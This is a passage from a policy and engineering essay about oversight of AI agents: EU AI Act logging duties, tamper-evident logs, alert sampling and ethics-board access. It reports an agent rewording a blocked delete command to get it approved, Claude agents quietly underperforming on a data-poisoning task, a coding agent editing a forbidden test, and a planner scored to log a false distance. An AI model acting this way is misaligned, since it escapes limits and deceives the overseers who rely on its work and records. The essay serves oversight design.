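Assessors also need to know how the systems work. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned, according to EconoTimes, that assessors who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A board that received only the model's reasoning traces could also miss this effect.

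### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to files is less useful if the people who can explain them are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

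The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish employees for handling secrets carelessly, even when the recipient is a trusted assessor, but it can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. In either case, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor that a set of transcripts is incomplete.

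A contract that listed what staff may tell an assessor, and through which channel, would remove part of this problem because employees could check it before speaking. An ethics board could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, as Schuett and colleagues describe. Since the board is bound to the company by its structure or by a contract, an employee could report a problem to it without making secrets public. Schuett and colleagues add that this works only if employees know about the board, trust it and can reach a member with relevant experience, and that a badly run scheme could make things worse.

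### Does an ethics board need live access?

The first argument for live access is speed. If a board meets every three months, a problem that begins on a random day waits about six and a half weeks on average for the next meeting. In that time, at the rate of the first five months, OpenAI's agents would complete about six million monitored coding sessions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research is preparing to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

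The timing does not mean that a board must watch events as they happen, though. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's security staff had weeks of warning but saw no need to stop the evaluation, and nobody had both the authority and the inclination to overrule them. A board that was notified of the activity and could meet within a few days would have had time to overrule them. Without the power to stop the evaluation, a board with a live feed could only have watched the breach.

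Boards deliberate slowly, partly because they have to hear several sides and give reasons, but they can speed up for urgent cases. In December 2023, the Oversight Board decided two cases about videos from the Israel–Hamas war 12 days after announcing them. Even that is far too slow for overseeing a coding agent, which can leak a file in seconds. A human supervisor or an automatic filter has to deal with actions that fast, under rules the board has approved beforehand.

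Live control would also blur responsibility. Suppose a board member watches the coding agent edit the forbidden test and says nothing. The company can later claim that the board saw the edit and did not object. If the member intervenes and makes things worse, the board has to judge its own conduct. A charter could state that reading a record does not mean approving it, and could bar anyone who intervened in a case from judging it. These rules would help with formal responsibility, but they would not stop the company's own teams from checking less carefully because they think the board is watching. Anthropic rightly says that outside evaluators do not reduce its accountability, but this principle is hard to enforce.

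The best argument for more access is that a selected record can mislead, as it did with cross-check. But a live feed can also be selective. If the company decides which systems feed into it, the board may see every coding session within seconds but nothing from an internal evaluation. To guard against this, a board needs a list of every system that keeps records, the right to search all of them without asking the teams concerned, and random samples that someone else draws, but it doesn't need any of these in real time.

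Live transfer protects a board against altered records even if nobody is watching. A company that hands over its records three months later has had time to edit or delete them. If the software sends a copy to storage outside the company's control as it writes each entry, the board can read the copy whenever it likes and compare it with the original to find later changes.

Such a copy would contain a lot of sensitive material. Coding transcripts can include passwords, unreleased designs and employees' private remarks, and the hospital robot's records could identify patients. One reply is that a board could see much more than it may publish, as METR's team does. However, each additional reader could leak the material, and a member who also advises a competitor should not see training secrets. The copy could stay encrypted until the board records a reason for opening part of it, with names removed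 unless they matter to the case. A company might still refuse these terms, and a board that exists by contract can only negotiate or resign, whereas public authorities may have a legal right to the records.

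## The EU AI Act and what agent software records

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, gives public authorities such a right. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duties to keep logs and show them to authorities do not apply yet. They will require a record of events but do not clearly require the record to include reasons.

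### What a high-risk system must log

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text, the log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. This leaves the provider a lot of room to decide which events to log. For the hospital robot, a collision would certainly be relevant, but a wait behind a patient might not.

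The article lists log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in camera footage. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. It can leave out input that produced no match, so nobody could use the minimum log to estimate how many wanted people the software missed.

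This list applies only to biometric systems, but BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives the four items as minimum requirements without that limit. A recruitment firm that followed it could log all four items and still not record the events that matter to applicants. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* is more useful to engineers. It suggests logging each output with details of how the system produced it, and tracking training runs and data versions, so that an engineer can trace unwanted behaviour to the data behind it.

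### Retention, oversight and access

Articles 19 and 26 of the 2024 text require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months of logs can be too few to reveal a pattern. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 20% of male applicants and 15% of equally qualified female applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about 900 applicants of each sex. A firm that gets 100 of each a month would have to keep its logs for nine months.

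Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies these to the nurse who supervises the hospital robot.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What the nurse needs |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Training, and figures on how often the detector fails |
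| Stay aware of automation bias | Reminders, and a second source of evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | The reason for the wait: Rule 12 and the width of the gap |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control that sends the robot round by the east corridor |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop button |

Of the oversight abilities listed in Article 14, only interpreting the system's output clearly depends on seeing its reasons, and the article does not require anyone to store what the nurse saw. The tablet could show "Rule 12: gap too narrow" for ten seconds and then discard it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a hospital could not assign it to a nurse who lacks permission to stop the robot.

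Article 21 lets an authority obtain the logs from the provider through a reasoned request, as far as the provider controls them, but it does not create a live feed. Under Article 74, authorities can also see documentation and training data, and source code if other ways of checking have failed. They still have to know what to ask for, as the Oversight Board did with cross-check. But a large company that gave an authority a misleading answer, like Facebook's "a small number of decisions", would risk a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

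### What applies in December 2026

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU postponed them by publishing *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reasons given in its recitals are delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable.

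| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus, including on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including logging, retention, oversight and access to logs |
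| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products |

The amended *Article 113* also postpones the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so provisions elsewhere in the Act that refer to high-risk systems will apply to few systems before December 2027.

The Act already places duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the models behind coding agents. Providers of the most capable models must, for example, track and report serious incidents, but they do not have to log every decision an agent makes. Most coding agents will remain outside Article 12 even in 2028, because writing software is not on the Annex III list.

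The hospital robot is a harder case. Under the Omnibus's recitals, an AI system is a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that serves only efficiency or convenience does not count. The people detector might qualify because it prevents collisions, while the software that schedules deliveries probably would not. A log limited to the detector would show the patient ahead, but not the deadline that the planner weighed against giving the patient space.

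### The draft logging standards

The Act leaves technical details to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a later one that August. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026. The logging standard is still a draft.

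As Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to supply the technical content, and the European standard EN 18229-1 is meant to connect it to the Act. As of June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, which would give companies about six months to adapt before the duties start.

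CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the 2025 draft of the international standard, makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. It requires the provider to explain and justify its criteria for logging an event, and an ethics board could use that explanation to find out what the log leaves out. The draft also says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that some situations need logs in real time while others allow later analysis.

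The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. If the hospital robot should have slowed down for a patient and did not, that failure could be an event. To record it, the software would need some way to determine that the robot should have slowed down.

Outsiders have trouble following this work because they have to buy CEN's drafts to read them in full. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies make decisions.

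### Events without reasons

Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose. In the European draft, this means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose the robot's log contained only "14:32:07 stopped, planner 4.2" and "14:32:41 moved off". An authority could confirm the version and see that the robot was making a delivery, but not which rule made it stop. Reasons appear only at level 4 of the scale in the IEEE's transparency standard.

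The definition might still require the log to include some of the facts behind a decision. If the provider promises a distance of 0.9 metres in its documentation, an authority needs the width of the free floor to check that promise. A log without the width might be enough if the provider promises only "a safe distance". A provider could therefore log less by promising less, which is a poor incentive.

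The international draft lists decisions among the things a log can include, but not reasons or rejected options. These could go in an optional annotation.

Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects someone, such as a rejected job applicant, that person can generally ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the deployer may write the explanation afterwards, and the article does not require the explanation to match any record made at the time of the decision.

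*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than from one bad output, so a log of inputs, outputs and errors will miss them. This is a sensible reading of the article's purposes, but the text of Article 12 does not mention delegation, and no authority has yet had to apply it.

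There is also a good argument against requiring systems to record reasons. A company whose robot runs on a neural network could comply by adding a module that writes plausible reasons, like the one that recorded "patient ahead" when glare had stopped the robot. The law would do better to require the records needed to test a reason: the inputs, the software version, the rules in force and, if the system compares options, the ones it rejected.

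### What agent software records in practice

Unlike the Act, *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, is specifically about agents that call tools and pass work to each other. It describes what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict, written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

| Part of the verdict | Auditor's question | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | It shows a database call but not the query or the result |
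| c, the context | What led up to it? | It omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| ν, compliance | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for the user's approval |
| r, responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that made the call but not the one that delegated the task |
| σ, integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can change an entry without anyone noticing |

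The paper measures separately whether evidence exists and whether it is good enough to use. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that matter, and the log lists all ten but has only three of the six fields an auditor needs for each. The log's action coverage is 100%, but its record fidelity is 50%. A vendor that advertised "complete logging" could be referring to action coverage.

Nian and colleagues compare eleven earlier works, including safety tests, runtime controls and audit frameworks, and find that none covers all five parts. Observability tools, which developers use to follow an agent's steps and find faults, do not address responsibility or integrity. The finding about these tools is plausible, since a developer fixing a bug rarely needs to prove who approved a step or that no colleague has edited the log. However, it rests on a 2024 survey of 17 tools rather than tests of current products,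 and some of the tools have probably changed since.

The paper's other evidence about existing software is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical, but did not count missing log fields. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses can make a log unreliable because an attacker may be able to control what the agent does. The results may not apply to commercial products, since the projects were open source and several came from research groups.

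The best evidence that developers could do better comes from Aegis, the filter that checks tool calls in milliseconds. It records allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states, with the full arguments and the policy decision, and protects the entries with signatures and a hash chain. However, it records only the immediate agent and session, not the whole line of delegation. Nian's group built Aegis and all the other tools behind the paper's evidence, and has not yet fully audited any working system.

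When logs are missing, an investigator can sometimes recover some information from the text that agents leave behind. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. With every agent identifier removed, it named the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time, which is better than the 4% or so that other methods achieved at most, but still far too unreliable for assigning blame.

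Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers one question on each of the five parts and a sixth on what happens when logs are missing. Aegis has no built-in recovery for missing logs. A hospital or a recruitment firm could ask for such a card before buying an agent, while it can still choose another product.

### An agent that deletes a database

Suppose a recruitment firm in 2028 uses an agent to rank applicants and manage its applicant database. On a Friday afternoon, an employee asks the agent to clear out old test records. The agent passes the job to a second agent, which tries to delete a table in the live database. The software blocks the command because deleting a table needs approval. The second agent rewords the command, somebody clicks "approve", and the command deletes 40,000 applications. The firm has no backup, and an authority asks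 for the logs.

Suppose also that the firm keeps a typical developer's trace. It lists the time, model, tool, command and result of each completed step, in a file that administrators can edit.

| The authority's question | Can the trace answer it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the deletion happen, and which command caused it? | Yes, if nobody has edited the trace | The trace, protected against changes |
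| Was it the live database? | Only if the command includes the database's address | A field for the live or test system |
| Had the software blocked an earlier attempt? | No, the trace lists only completed steps | An entry for every blocked attempt |
| Did the action need approval, and who gave it? | No | The rule in force, the person's identity and the time |
| Who asked for the deletion? | Only the second agent's part is clear | A link from the employee's request through both agents |
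| Why did the agent choose that table? | No, but a reasoning trace might offer a lead | Everything the agent could read at that moment |
| Has anyone changed the record? | No | Protection that reveals changes |

The most surprising gap is that the records omit the approver, because this information concerns a person rather than a neural network. Article 12 expressly requires the names of human checkers only for remote biometric identification. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists traceable identity and auditability as separate principles among its ten for managing the risks of agents.

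A name alone would not settle who was responsible. The employee may have seen only "Remove test records?", so the log should keep the exact wording of the request. It should also show whether a person or a standing rule approved the command. Many Claude Code users have written such rules, and a rule's author may never have seen the command it allows.

The agent's stated reason needs a separate test, like the one for Claude's route on Mars. If its reasoning trace contains "these look like test records", an investigator could rerun the task several times with the table clearly labelled as live and see whether the agent still deletes it.

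The records may also be spread across several companies. The model's developer has the records of model calls, the agent's vendor has the delegation records, the recruitment firm has the approval records, and a hosting company has the database log. An authority can ask each company for its records, but without a shared session identifier it would have to match the entries by time. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records as an unsolved problem.

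If the agent had deleted only 300 applications, the firm might not have noticed until an applicant complained eight months later. By then, the firm could lawfully have deleted the logs, which it had to keep for only six months. The European draft standard requires longer retention when a hazard can cause irreversible harm, but only for hazards the provider has identified. It would help only if someone had thought of accidental deletion.

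If the same accident happened in December 2026, the authority could not yet rely on the AI Act's logging duties. But EU data protection law already treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The firm would normally have to report it within 72 hours, and the data protection authority could demand the information it needed to investigate. If the software had never stored the approver's name, the firm would have to ask its staff who gave the approval.

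## One log for three readers: a worked design

Suppose a company runs 200 of the hospital robots across ten hospitals, and each robot logs 500 decisions a day, such as waiting, changing route or asking for help. The fleet then logs 100,000 decisions a day, slightly more than one a second. Nurses are the supervisors, the company runs mission control, and the hospitals have set up the ethics board. The example and its figures are invented. Several parts of the design come from published systems, but nobody has tested the whole design.

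### Three views of one entry

At 14:32:07, robot 118 stops behind the patient with the walking frame and writes the sample entry from the first section. At 14:34 the patient sits down to rest, and the nurse sends the robot round by the east corridor after all. The software adds a second entry for the override and links it to the first. Each reader gets a different view of the two entries.

| | Nurse | Mission control | Ethics board |
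|---|---|---|---|
| View | "Waiting behind a patient. Too narrow to pass. Arrival 14:41." | Robot 118 waiting since 14:32, three minutes behind plan; 11 other robots waiting | Rule 12 ruled out passing; Rule 4 ruled out the east corridor; a nurse overrode Rule 4 |
| More detail on request | Distances and rejected options | Full entry, telemetry and a replay of the planner | Full entry without the patient's identity |
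| Controls | Stop, change route, call for help | Change goals and routes, withdraw a robot | Change a rule, suspend a behaviour, demand a file |
| Delay | Under a second | Under a minute | One day for serious cases, a month for the rest |

The nurse sees one line because, in experiments, showing operators the main reason helped them, but adding more details sometimes cancelled the benefit. Most entries never reach a nurse. If each robot asks for a decision five times a day, the fleet makes 1,000 requests a day, or ten for each of 100 nurses. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, far more than a nurse would get in a day.

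Mission control starts from deviations. Robot 118's three-minute wait matters little by itself, but if 11 other robots are waiting at the same time, the waits may have a common cause.

The board starts with counts. Suppose Rule 12 determined 6,000 actions in a month and nurses overrode 900 of them. If 600 of the overrides came from one ward, the rule may not suit that ward's narrow corridors, or the nurses there may be in too much of a hurry. The board then reads every serious case, such as a collision, and a random sample of entries.

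Fixed code produces all three views from the same stored entries, and every view shows each entry's number. If the nurse and the board disagree about what the robot reported, they can open the same entry and compare.

The robot should write to the log before each action, after it and whenever an error occurs, as *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes for the audit trails of AI agents. If robot 118 loses power while turning round, the entry made before the turn will show what it was trying to do.

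### Access and redaction

A nurse can read the log for the robots on their own ward during their shift. Mission control can read the log for the whole fleet, and the board can search every entry with identities removed. Both must record a reason before opening a camera image. Nobody can edit or delete an entry.

The software also logs who read what, as Yu recommends. This protects staff as well as patients. If a manager looked up one nurse's overrides forty times in a week, the nurse's representative could find out and ask why.

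Removing names is not enough to hide a patient's identity, since "patient with walking frame, Ward 6, 14:32" may fit only one person. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a program that detects sensitive data in an AI agent's traffic while the agent runs. A similar program could replace names and room numbers with codes, but it could easily miss a description like the one above. A person should therefore check any entry the board wants to publish.

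For material that stays confidential, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) splits each entry into a short record and encrypted contents. The record holds the entry's number, time and a hash of the contents. Each entry has its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. An investigator who needs three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot open the other entries. Anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can open the entire batch.

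The contents should also include a random number. Otherwise, someone could guess the patient's name, hash the guessed entry and see whether the result matched the record.

The same arrangement lets the company erase a patient's data without breaking the log. The company destroys the entry's key, and the hash remains as evidence that an entry existed. It must also destroy or replace the batch key, because the software could otherwise use that key to recompute the entry's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies data protection law.

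### Who prevails when two bodies disagree

The rule of thumb in this design is that the more cautious choice holds until somebody with authority settles the dispute.

| Disagreement | What happens at once | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse stops a robot and mission control wants it to continue | The robot stays stopped | The ward's senior nurse |
| Mission control withdraws a robot and a nurse wants its medicine | The robot parks and staff fetch the medicine | Mission control |
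| Mission control wants to relax Rule 12 and the board objects | The rule stays as it is | The board |
| The board suspends passing and mission control objects | Robots stop passing patients | The board, with an appeal to the hospitals' medical director |
| A nurse overrides a rule that the board set | The override stands if the rule allows overrides | The board, for future cases |

The more cautious choice is not always obvious. A stopped robot may be blocking a fire door or carrying blood to an operating theatre, so "stop" should mean "move to the nearest safe place and call someone to fetch the load". A ban on passing patients also delays medicine, which mission control can see and the board may not, so the design includes an appeal that the medical director must decide within a day.

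Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping. Sharma and Shah recommend dual control, or approval by two people, for actions with a large impact. Here, one person from mission control and one from the hospital would both have to approve restarting a suspended behaviour. The request should list every earlier stop and its cause, so nobody approves a restart without knowing what others have found, as happened in the Hugging Face case.

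### How many alerts people can read

Nobody can read 100,000 entries a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose 10 entries a day contain a real problem, the software catches 90% of them, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless entries. The number of alerts is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009.

At three minutes each, the alerts take about 50 hours to read, a day's work for seven people. Fewer than 1% of them are real, so a reader who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

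| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real problems among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 5.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 1 hour |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves 45 hours a day. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one alert, though a real one.

In practice, a stricter setting usually misses more real problems. Suppose the software reaches the 0.1% rate only by letting detection fall to 70%, so that it produces 107 alerts, 7 of them real. The stricter setting could still be the better choice. If tired readers recognise only two thirds of the real problems among 1,009 alerts, they find 6, one fewer than fresh readers who recognise all 7 among 107 alerts.

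Grouping alerts also helps because false alarms often share a cause. If glare in one corridor sets off 300 alerts, a reader can check ten of them and send an engineer to the corridor. The other 290 could still include a real problem, so the reader should choose the ten at random and also check any alert that coincides with a complaint.

Alert software checks only for what its designers expected. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, describes a group of Claude agents searching for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent had doubts about the task, decided only to polish existing methods, and recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents followed its example. The automatic scores stayed normal, and the staff noticed only after three days, when somebody wondered why progress was slow and read the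 notebook. Mission control and the board therefore need to read some raw entries that no alert has selected.

### How many entries to sample

The formula for sampling transcripts in the section on outside assessors also applies to log entries. If a share p of them is faulty, setting 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to 95% gives a sample size of

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a fault in 1 of 10,000 entries, n is again about 30,000. An AI model could read that many entries quickly, but people would need 1,500 hours at three minutes per entry.

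A part-time board might spend 15 hours a month reviewing the log, enough for 300 entries. That sample gives it a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 entry in 100, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects 1 in 10,000. If the board finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of entries are faulty, but in this fleet that could still mean almost 1,000 faulty entries a day.

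The board can save time by searching the symbolic log for the entries most likely to matter. Suppose Rules 4 and 12 conflict in 2,000 of the day's entries, and all ten faulty entries are among them. One in 200 of these entries is then faulty, so reading 600 gives a 95% chance of finding a fault and takes 30 hours. But this sample would miss a robot that failed to notice patients at all, because Rule 12 would not appear in its entries, so the board should still choose some entries at random from the whole log.

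These figures also assume that the reader recognises every fault on sight. A reader who recognises only half of the faults must read about twice as many entries. The board could have an AI model read the whole log instead, but the model would raise false alarms too, and people would again have to review alerts like those in the table above.

### Showing that nobody has changed an entry

Sampling is of little use if somebody can tidy up the log first. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain, which the software builds in three steps:

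1. It hashes the first entry: h₁ = H(entry₁).
2. It hashes the second entry together with that result: h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁).
3. It continues in the same way, so that hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Suppose an employee changes the gap in entry 500 from 0.6 to 1.0 metres. The hash of entry 500 no longer matches the one built into entry 501. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 500 to the end of the log.

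Someone who controls the whole log can do that. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that any audit log under the operator's control may show tampering, but that outsiders still have to trust the operator. The remedy is to send the latest hash to somebody else at regular intervals. If the robots' central server sends one to the ethics board every minute, an employee has at most a minute to rewrite an entry undetected, and only about 70 entries are exposed at a time.

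A chain is awkward for checking a single entry, because the checker has to recompute the hashes that follow it. A Merkle tree solves this. With four entries, A to D, it works like this:

1. The software hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes them in pairs: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results to get the root, H(ab, cd), and sends the root to the board.

To prove that entry C is in the log, the company gives the board C and the hashes d and ab. The board computes c from C, then cd from c and d, and then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the root on the board's own server, entry C is unchanged. The board learns nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

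Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 100,000 entries falls between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072), so proving one entry takes about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs 3 kilobytes of proof. This fleet would take more than two years to write that many entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested both methods on a log of 10,000 simulated events by editing or deleting an entry at ten different positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last entry, which had no entry after it. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. Neither method could detect when a company kept two consistent logs and showed different ones to different readers. Comparing the logs with a root published earlier revealed the second log every time.

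The researchers published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events, which is one day of this fleet's log. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties cannot agree on a neutral place to keep the roots. The hospitals, the company and the board can agree to keep them on the board's server, so they do not need a blockchain.

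### An unchanged entry can still be false

A hash protects whatever the robot wrote, including errors and fabrications. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay*, using the software that runs a coding agent and writes its record. They added a hash chain and made the software falsify the record, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

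Careful reading does not reliably detect tampering. The researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records and gave them to AI models and people. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37%. Records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program, dropped some of the model's tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs, and each record still looked complete.

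A separate program kept a second log of the messages to and from the model and of the processes that ran. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check in this way.

The hospital already has other systems that could independently record what its robots do. Lifts and automatic doors keep their own logs, and ceiling sensors could measure distances in busy corridors. If robot 118 logs that it was waiting on one floor at 14:33 but the lift log shows it on another, one of the records is wrong.

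The second writer needs a source of evidence separate from the data the robot uses. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the ledger of messages contained the same false result. The ledger of processes exposed the change because it held the test program's own failure code. Similarly, a copy of the robot's laser data would not reveal a drip stand that the laser missed, but a ceiling sensor might.

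Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a procedure for checking what a company says about its system. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the company has to state the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records with their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the hospital fleet, a claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
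|---|---|
| Policy | Rule 12 in rule set 17: at least 0.9 metres when passing a patient |
| Actions and period | Every pass by any of the 200 robots in March |
| Records and writers | Decision logs, written by the robots; distances, written by the hospitals' ceiling sensors |
| Verdict | One confirmed pass below 0.9 metres contradicts the claim; evidence on every pass is needed to support it; otherwise it is undecidable |

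Even a thousand good passes do not establish the claim, because one bad pass would refute it. If the ceiling sensors on one ward were off for a day and the other records show no violation, the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao treats the lost data as a separate failure of record-keeping, not as proof that a robot broke the rule.

A second system needs to record approvals too. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. Because the firm's policy requires an approval on that server, this email contradicts the firm's claim. If a nurse lets a robot pass at 0.8 metres, the hospital's login system should record the nurse's identity and the exact distance they approved. Even that record would not show whether the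 nurse understood the request.

### Storage, clocks and outages

Text takes little space to store. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a fully protected event took up 512 bytes and took about 48 millionths of a second to record. At that size, the fleet's log grows by 51 megabytes a day, or about 19 gigabytes a year. A ledger kept by a second writer may be larger than the log it checks. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it took up 2.8 times as much space, mainly because some programs rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

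Images need more storage. At about 0.3 megabytes each, the size in the ethical black box draft, one image per decision would add 31 gigabytes a day. The robot can keep its images for a week and put only their hashes in the log. If a patient complains within that week, the hospital can copy the image and use the hash to prove that it is the original.

If two machines' clocks differ, the log can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the nurse presses "stop" at 14:34:10 by the tablet's clock, and the robot starts to pass at 14:34:09 by its own. The robot seems to have moved before the command. But if its clock is three seconds behind the tablet's, it moved two seconds after the nurse pressed the button.

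Each entry should therefore have a sequence number as well as a time, as Sharma and Shah also recommend. The number gives the order of events within one robot. To help investigators compare machines, the robot logs the identifier of each command when it receives it. An investigator can then see that the robot "started to pass" (entry 311) before it "received stop command 88" (entry 312). The robots also log how far their clocks were off at each correction. If two events on different machines are closer together than that error and no message links them, investigators cannot tell which came first.

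The server can also detect some outages from gaps in the sequence numbers. If entry 312 arrives right after entry 307, four entries are missing. The loss of the most recent entries leaves no gap, so each robot also sends a heartbeat every minute. If only the network fails, the robot keeps working and stores its entries until the connection returns. If it can no longer write to its own storage, it finishes any movement it has begun, parks and calls for help.

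An outage in the monitoring software is harder to notice, because a lack of alerts can also mean that nothing is wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* explains that a switch intended for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it was later able to scan them with another model and have people check 62 that were flagged. It found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

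The hospital fleet should have separate switches for its safety rules, its log and its alerts. Mission control can insert a fake collision into the alert system every morning. If no alert arrives within five minutes, somebody has to find out why.

### When the robot learns from its own log

The company will want to use the log to improve the robots. This is risky if the entries affect the score a robot is trained to maximise. Suppose a new learned planner also writes its own log entries. It gains one point for every minute it saves and loses ten points whenever a reviewer objects to an entry.

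| What the robot does | What it logs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the patient | "Gap too narrow" | 0 |
| Squeezes past, saving three minutes | Gap of 0.6 m | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Squeezes past, saving three minutes | Gap of 1.0 m | 3 |

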